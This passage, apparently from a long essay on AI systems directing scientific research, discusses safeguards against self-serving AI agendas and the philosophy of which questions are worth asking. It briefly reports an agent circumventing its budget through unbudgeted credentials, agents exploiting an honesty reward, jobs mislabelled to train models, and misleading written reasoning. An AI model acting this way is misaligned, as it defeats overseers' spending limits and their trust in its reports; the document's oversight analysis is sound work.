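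Thorstad adds that language models understand what people mean better than the simple agents in older examples. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is reassuring about what the model knows, but a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long research project, since even the Opus 5 agent could presumably have explained why budgets exist.

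### Promises with dates

AI research that builds useful tools and AI research that serves only itself can look identical for years, because in both cases the money goes to AI first and the benefits are promised for later. One way to tell them apart is to require a system, before it spends money on AI research as a means to something else, to state who should benefit, how, by what date, and with what probability. For example, it might give a new protein model a 70% chance of leading to a drug candidate for the parasitic infection by the end of 2029. Someone independent of the system would check the result on that date.

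Honest research often fails, so the funder would learn little from one missed date and more from a series of them. If a system were right to give each of ten independent projects a 70% chance of delivering on time, the chance that three or fewer would do so is about 1%. A funder who saw only three deliver would have good reason to discount the system's next promises, whether it had been deceptive or too optimistic.

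The benefit promised from an AI tool has to lie outside AI. If a better model counted as a benefit, each tool could be justified by the next one it helped build. A system could revise its forecast of when the benefit will arrive during the project, but the original date should stay on record. The funder also needs to know what the money would have achieved otherwise. To estimate this, it could choose a group of similar problems, pay for AI tools on a random half of them and for direct research on the rest, and compare the results.

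This test would be unfair to basic science, because nobody working on early lasers could have promised eye surgery by 1987. The test should therefore apply only to research that a system justifies by its later uses. A system could then avoid the test by calling its AI research basic science, so the funder would have to limit how much AI research could qualify.

A faster check could use the title swap from Trabelsi and colleagues' salary experiment. A funder could write two versions of a proposal for a new tool, with the same cost, chance of success and promised benefits, but describe the tool as an AI model in one and a microscope in the other. If a judge consistently scored the AI version higher, it would be overrating AI. The check could take an afternoon, though it wouldn't show whether the promised benefits were real.

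### Judges, budgets and reasons

The most obvious safeguard is to have one system propose research and another judge it. That should stop a system from approving its own proposals, but two models from different companies may still both favor model-written text. One remedy is to rewrite all proposals in the same style before judging them, as TIGER's developers do with ideas. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own by a third to a half. Hiding who wrote each proposal would also help. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a label alone can influence AI judges, and 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 included a statement about their use of AI.

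People should judge at least a random sample of the proposals. Sharma and colleagues found that human reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than AI working alone, so keeping a person involved seems to help even when AI does part of the work.

Spending caps by purpose would limit the damage when judgment fails. Sahoo proposes legally protected budgets for preventing long-term problems, which governments could not divert during a crisis. A research funder could similarly protect money for work that serves people directly. But a tighter cap on AI research can leave less for that work. In the example with pooled earnings, parasite research would have 81 units after ten years if AI research were capped at 50% of the budget, but only 63 if it were capped at 30%.

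Caps also have to cover everything an agent can reach. The Opus 5 agent got around its budget because its credentials gave access to an account that the budget didn't cover. A second AI system monitoring the run noticed and alerted the researchers.

A limit on what agents use computing for is harder to enforce than a limit on how much they use. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, the cluster's scheduling program stopped agents from touching one another's jobs, but nothing stopped an agent from changing what its own jobs did. A job labelled as parasite research could therefore be training a language model. To enforce a limit on use, somebody would have to check what a sample of the jobs actually does.

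Published reasons are easy to require, but they can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may be misleading, or may justify a choice after the fact. If funding depended on good reasons, they would become another proxy to exploit, much as Anthropic's agents exploited the reward for honesty. Reasons are more useful when they contain checkable predictions, and when the system also publishes the proposals it rejected. An auditor could then look for patterns, such as the system rejecting medical studies for risks it accepts in AI studies.

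### Measuring automated AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research and how well people oversee it. Five are especially relevant to the risk of a self-serving research agenda.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI systems are setting research priorities | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |
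| Compute by use | Whether more computing goes to internal AI work than to customers | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Capital share | Whether spending is moving from people to computing | Chip prices and large training runs also change it |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Actual practice may differ from the written rules |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | AI systems may avoid detection |

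The capital share is the simplest to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

If a company spends $60 million of a $100 million research budget on compute, its capital share is 60%. A rise to 80% could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that chips cost more. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. For example, growth in AI's role in important decisions would be more worrying if people were also finding more faults in its work.

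Companies would collect most of these figures themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the results or gather the data. Governments could receive the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish only totals for the industry. Auditors would also need the computing logs and the original promises to judge whether an agenda was self-serving, because a company could report its capital share accurately even if its research benefited nobody.

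The metrics cover research on AI, so they wouldn't show whether a system responsible for all of science was neglecting medicine. Such a system should also report how it divided its budget among improving AI, building tools for other fields and doing research that directly benefits people, and what share of the promised benefits arrived on time.

Many of the metrics also show changes only after they have happened, and some important changes could barely affect them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that has automated all but one of its research tasks, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last task could greatly speed up AI progress while changing the metrics only slightly. A company should therefore record who chose each major research question, since the other metrics might barely change when people stop making those choices.

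## Who should decide what is worth knowing?

Recording who chose each question matters only if the choice belongs to someone in particular. There are endlessly many truths, and nobody has a reason to look for most of them. A good question therefore needs more than a true answer, even if it would be equally good whoever picked it. A machine with a camera could measure the distances between a million grains of sand and report billions of results, all new and true. Philosophers disagree about what such results lack.

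### Sand and stars

*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor, 2012) compares knowing the distance between two grains of sand with knowing that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Nearly everyone would rather know how stars form, although that knowledge has no obvious use.

Practical use can't explain this preference. If anything, counting the sand is more useful, because an engineer protecting a coast might want to know how many grains are on the beach.

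Explanatory reach is a better criterion. Knowing how stars form helps to explain why there is a Sun, whereas knowing the number of grains on a beach explains almost nothing. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's significance graphs as structures that illustrate which questions are significant and how. A question can be significant because it would help to answer another significant question, but at least one question must be significant for some other reason. Weinberg's test of which fields are waiting for an answer has the same limitation. Explanatory reach alone is not enough, because a formula that predicted the number of grains on every beach in the world would explain thousands of facts that nobody wanted explained.

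Curiosity could be the starting point. Krenn and Champion report a standard view in psychology that people find something interesting when it is new and complex but they feel they could understand it. The sand is easy to understand but not complex, while the stars are both. By this standard, a proof in 17 million lines of Lean would not be interesting until somebody made it readable, which seems wrong if the theorem is deep. People are also curious about different things, so someone would have to choose whose curiosity the system follows.

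The remaining possibility is that knowledge is good in itself. But if every truth is equally good, a truth about sand is worth as much as a truth about stars, so many philosophers have concluded that inquiry must aim at significant truth, not just any truth. Treanor thinks this argument is mistaken because it counts truths by the sentence, which he compares to measuring whisky by the swig. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only about the daughter, even though each can state what they know in one sentence. The sentence about stars may likewise contain far more truth than the one about sand.

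Treanor may well be right that the argument fails, but he doesn't offer a way to measure the amount of truth in a sentence, and a record of a million grains might contain a great deal of truth. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also denies that valuing truth for its own sake means valuing all truths equally, but doesn't provide a ranking. Explanatory reach is probably the most useful of the four accounts for a research system, because the system can partly check it by seeing which other results depend on an answer, though the system still needs a list of things worth explaining.

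### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, thinks that the list of significant questions should reflect everybody's aims. He first discards questions that would be disastrous to answer in public, such as how to make a bomb as powerful as a nuclear one from ingredients anyone can get. He also discards questions so irrelevant to human well-being that working on them would waste time. Far too many questions remain, so he proposes that the significant ones are those that an ideal group of people would choose. He calls research that matches their choices well-ordered science.

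The group represents every point of view, including those of people likely to live in the future. Experts first teach the members what scientists know and might soon find out, and correct the members' factual mistakes. The members then reconsider what they want, and each tries to help the others achieve their aims. They look for the set of projects that would advance everyone's aims as far as possible without neglecting anybody's. They also decide how accurate and reliable each answer needs to be. The answers have to reach the people who need them in a form they can understand.

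Suppose the group has three members: a farmer whose children have the parasitic infection from the earlier example, an office worker with the skin complaint, and a retired teacher who loves prime numbers. At first each wants the whole budget. Then they learn that a cheap cream already helps most people with the skin complaint, that a drug for the parasite looks feasible, and that number theory costs little. They might agree to spend most of the money on the drug, a little on number theory, and a little on finding out why so few patients use the cream. Voters in a rich country, where many people have the skin complaint and nobody has the parasite, could easily have chosen to fund another cream.

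This procedure could still work if demand and need signals faded, because it starts from people's aims. Someone who is healthy and well fed still wants to achieve or understand certain things and can tell others about them, though these aims would not appear in a table of disease burdens.

### Can anyone know what the group would choose?

Kitcher thinks it would be absurd to try to assemble and teach representatives of all the world's points of view, so he doesn't suggest holding the conversation. He treats the conclusions he imagines them reaching as a target that ordinary institutions can approach in other ways.

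Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's imagined group would choose. He compares it with the group imagined by the political philosopher John Rawls, whose members choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Philosophers still dispute what Rawls's group would choose, even though he assumed that its members all want the same basic goods and choose from a short list. The choices of Kitcher's group are harder to predict because its members have conflicting aims, some haven't been born, and they must produce a complete budget covering fields as different as health, education and cosmology.

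Kitcher does claim to know one of the group's conclusions. In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) call it the fair-share principle, the earlier rule of funding research in proportion to the harm each disease does. Kitcher limits this to equally tractable diseases and says many diseases of the poor get a hundredth of their fair share or less.

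Larroulet Philippi replies that the group might prefer other principles. Suppose two diseases cause equal suffering, but progress against the second costs twice as much. A group that wanted the greatest total benefit would favor the first disease. A group that wanted equal effort for all patients would split the money evenly, and one that wanted equal results would give two thirds of it to the second disease. Kitcher's description of the group doesn't determine which it would choose. Gathering a few real people wouldn't settle the matter either, because they wouldn't understand every line of research or devote themselves to one another's wishes.

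Keren (2013) goes further in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, arguing that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons support measuring science against such a conversation.

Larroulet Philippi's objection seems decisive against using the ideal as a benchmark for a whole research budget. It is weaker against Kitcher's practical advice, which is to survey what science could now achieve, review human needs everywhere, and have a representative group study both before dividing the resources. People could accept that group's decision because the process was fair, as they accept an election result, without believing that it matched the ideal. They can also recognise some improvements without knowing what the ideal is. For example, a disease that gets a hundredth of its fair share is underfunded on any of the principles above.

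### Majorities and free inquiry

Scientists often fear that public control would put ignorant people in charge. Kitcher shares this fear, according to American Scientist's review of his work. He rejects "vulgar democracy", in which the majority chooses the projects, but he also rejects leaving the choice to scientists, whether alone or with their funders. His alternative, "enlightened democracy", gives the decision to representatives whom scientists have taught.

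Teaching corrects errors of fact, but a majority could understand number theory and still not care about it. Kitcher's retired teacher is protected because the others want to help her, and no real meeting can guarantee that. A funder could instead reserve part of the budget for minority interests, much as a research system can reserve places for ideas it ranks low. Whoever teaches the representatives also has a great deal of influence over what they decide. If an AI system both taught them and carried out the research, it could steer the agenda by choosing which projects to describe as promising.

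Other scientists object that researchers should be free to choose what they study. Kitcher considers this attitude a holdover from the seventeenth century, when research was a pastime for gentlemen who could study what they liked. (The Royal Society excluded tradesmen and didn't elect a woman until 1945.) Scientists' choices now affect everybody, so he thinks everybody has a claim to be heard.

Kitcher adds that his group would not abandon pure research. Its members would know that Thomas Hunt Morgan's work on fruit flies eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of modern medicine. They might also fund a question with no expected use because many people wanted to know the answer. Polanyi would reply that nobody can foresee where research leads. Kitcher agrees that Copernicus's attempt to fix the church calendar led unexpectedly to a revolution in astronomy, but he points out that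 families also make plans for an uncertain future and revise them.

His answer still leaves pure mathematics dependent on how many people find it interesting. That would matter less in a world of abundance. When people are dying of a curable infection, the money for a mathematician's salary could pay for their treatment instead. If few people were ill and AI could prove a theorem in an afternoon, the group would lose very little by letting curious people use it for that. The conflict would continue over whatever remained scarce, such as time on a large telescope.

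### What patients ask for

Some organisations already set research priorities without prices. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships, each covering one condition or area of care. A partnership collects questions through a survey, removes those that existing research has answered, and holds a workshop to agree on the ten most important.

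Patients and clinicians in the partnerships chose different priorities from researchers. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the treatments in the partnerships' priorities with those in registered trials. Drugs accounted for 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Companies have an obvious reason to test what they can sell, but the gap between 18% and 37% suggests that even researchers with nothing to sell favor drugs more than patients and clinicians do. This may be partly because a pill is easier to test than a change in how a clinic organizes its care, for example.

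These partnerships depend on need, since people join them because of an illness. In 2015 the Netherlands invited anyone to submit questions for its national research agenda, and panels of researchers grouped the roughly 11,700 submissions into 140 questions. People could ask about anything, so such a call would still work in a country where hardly anyone was ill. But it leaves out Kitcher's stage of learning and reconsidering. A citizens' assembly comes closer to including it, because its randomly chosen members hear from experts and discuss the subject before making recommendations.

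### Could AI represent the public?

Meetings are too slow for an autonomous research system that may have thousands of choices to make in a day, but an AI model of the public could answer at once. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

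Kitcher's procedure is harder because it requires predicting what people would want after they had learned more and listened to one another. AI can at least help with the listening. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model read the opinions of a small group and draft a statement for the whole group to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The experiment covered British public policy, and neither study covered what science should investigate.

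A direct and fairly inexpensive test would be to have a model read the survey responses before a James Lind Alliance workshop and predict the final ten questions. If the model did no better than a simple count of the most frequent requests, it would have failed to predict what the discussion added. Success would not show that the model could do the same for cosmology, where participants have less personal experience to draw on.

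Nobody can run such a test for future people. A model trained on today's writing will probably attribute today's opinions to them, and nobody will be able to correct it for decades. What people study now will also influence what their grandchildren care about, so a system that chose research on behalf of future people would partly be choosing their values. A safer approach would be to imagine several very different future populations and favor research that would be useful to all of them, such as recording species before they die out.

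### Machines that choose badly and people who have to choose

Khosrowi distinguishes two reasons for not letting AI systems set the goals of research. The first is that they may do it badly. Research papers seldom state the values behind them, and a system that learned from those papers might not anticipate a major change in what people care about. Better systems could overcome this problem. The second is that, on some views, a discovery is significant only because people played the right part in deciding that it was, and no improvement in AI could replace that part. Khosrowi doesn't say whether he accepts such a view. He adds that if science aims simply at truth, and machines find it more efficiently, perhaps they should set the agenda.

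Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, defend the principled view. They argue that an AI system shouldn't choose the questions even if it knew human values perfectly. They compare this to an election, which even a perfect forecast couldn't replace, because citizens give the result its authority by deliberating and voting. They believe that people form their values partly through deliberation, so a community that skipped it would lose a way of deciding what it cares about.

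The analogy with elections is convincing for some research but not all of it. An election gives the winner power over people who voted for someone else. Deciding whether to develop a technology that everyone will have to live with also gives some people power over others, as does dividing a health budget between diseases. Choosing which of two theorems to prove first doesn't, and it is hard to see what would be missing if a machine chose well. Heidari and Mohseni partly agree, and would reserve full deliberation for important decisions. They would delegate many routine ones, as long as people set the standards and can reject what the system proposes.

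The public and its institutions should decide the goals and uses of research, while researchers should decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. These responsibilities overlap in decisions such as how much evidence is enough to approve a drug that could have serious side effects.

### Goals that change during the work

It may seem that people could state their goals once and leave the rest to machines. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of the field, describes such an arrangement formally. The scientist provides a set of goals

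G = {g₁, …, gₘ}

and the agents pursue subgoals within it. The scientist decides what to achieve and why, and no longer has to work out how.

The most important of Khosrowi's four objections is that people often discover their goals during the research. Computer scientists were already working on machine learning when they saw that their systems could be biased, argued about what fairness required, and changed what they studied. Similarly, a programme to cure the parasitic infection might reveal that most patients catch it again from the water within a year. The people who asked for a drug might then prefer research on wells, but a system that kept to its original goal would go on improving the drug.

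Khosrowi also raises more practical objections. A system's recommendations may reflect values that nobody chose. Researchers in a hurry to publish may accept its suggestions without asking whether they serve the stated goals, and it is unclear what institution could stop them. Most existing systems also give users no way to ask for recommendations based on particular values. He mentions Google's AI co-scientist as a possible exception, since users can describe their research problem to it in detail.

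These objections count only against setting goals once and never revisiting them. A funder could require a review after every major result and whenever an agent finds evidence that the goal is mistaken. Somebody has to add these reviews deliberately. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that when agents both run and review research, there is no step at which anyone asks whether to produce or release a result. It cites a drug-discovery model that, once redirected to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, took under six hours to propose tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known nerve agents.

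### Finding things out for oneself

People value finding an answer themselves as well as knowing it. Alpöge would probably have been less happy to read somebody else's proof of the Riemann hypothesis than to find one. Krenn and Champion suggest that competition drives some scientists, and that knowing their lives are short drives others. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics, and say that scientists would still want to know how it did so.

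That wish is for understanding, which people can have without being the first to discover something. Heidari and Mohseni consider understanding valuable in its own right, and useful because people who understand a result can notice when it stops being reliable. They propose labelling results that people have verified but not understood, and prioritising explanations of those whose failure would do the most harm. Doctors could still use the labelled results, just as they used general anaesthesia for more than a century before anyone fully understood it.

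The wish to be first is harder to satisfy, because an AI system that solves a problem takes that chance away from everyone. It could leave some problems alone, or keep its solutions sealed so that people who want to try still can. This seems reasonable for a theorem that nothing else depends on, but it would be indefensible for the parasite, because people would suffer while waiting for a cure. Heidari and Mohseni concede that people may sometimes put speed ahead of understanding when the need is extreme, but want them to decide this democratically.

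### What scientists want to keep

In late 2026 Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reported interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. They were glad to hand over large datasets, coding and paperwork, but wanted scientists to help decide which tasks agents take on. Some were excited about faster progress and others worried whether human scientists would still have a role. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Four people interviewed for *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) all wanted decisions, interpretation and validation to stay with a person. They also wanted AI to criticise their ideas instead of simply obeying.

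In the opinion article *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) rejects autonomous research tools altogether. He fears that people who only check a machine's work will lose control over what counts as science, and would rather have AI check people's work.

These are small samples of people whose jobs are at stake, and Kitcher would point out that they are not the public. The role they want to keep is also already passing to AI in some places. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes experiments in which the agents chose the problems.

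A person can also be in charge of the decision in name only. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) recommends more than spot-checking and approving what an AI system produces. Heidari and Mohseni note that nobody can observe whether a researcher who pursues an AI system's top-ranked question really chose it. They propose that a named researcher answer for each question, give reasons for pursuing it, and have real authority to refuse it. That is practical for a laboratory with ten projects. If a system proposed 10,000 questions in an afternoon, a researcher working 40 hours a week would have about 14 seconds for each to approve them all in a week, and would need nearly five years to spend an hour on each. People could still decide which programmes the questions should belong to, set the standards for choosing among them, and examine a random sample.
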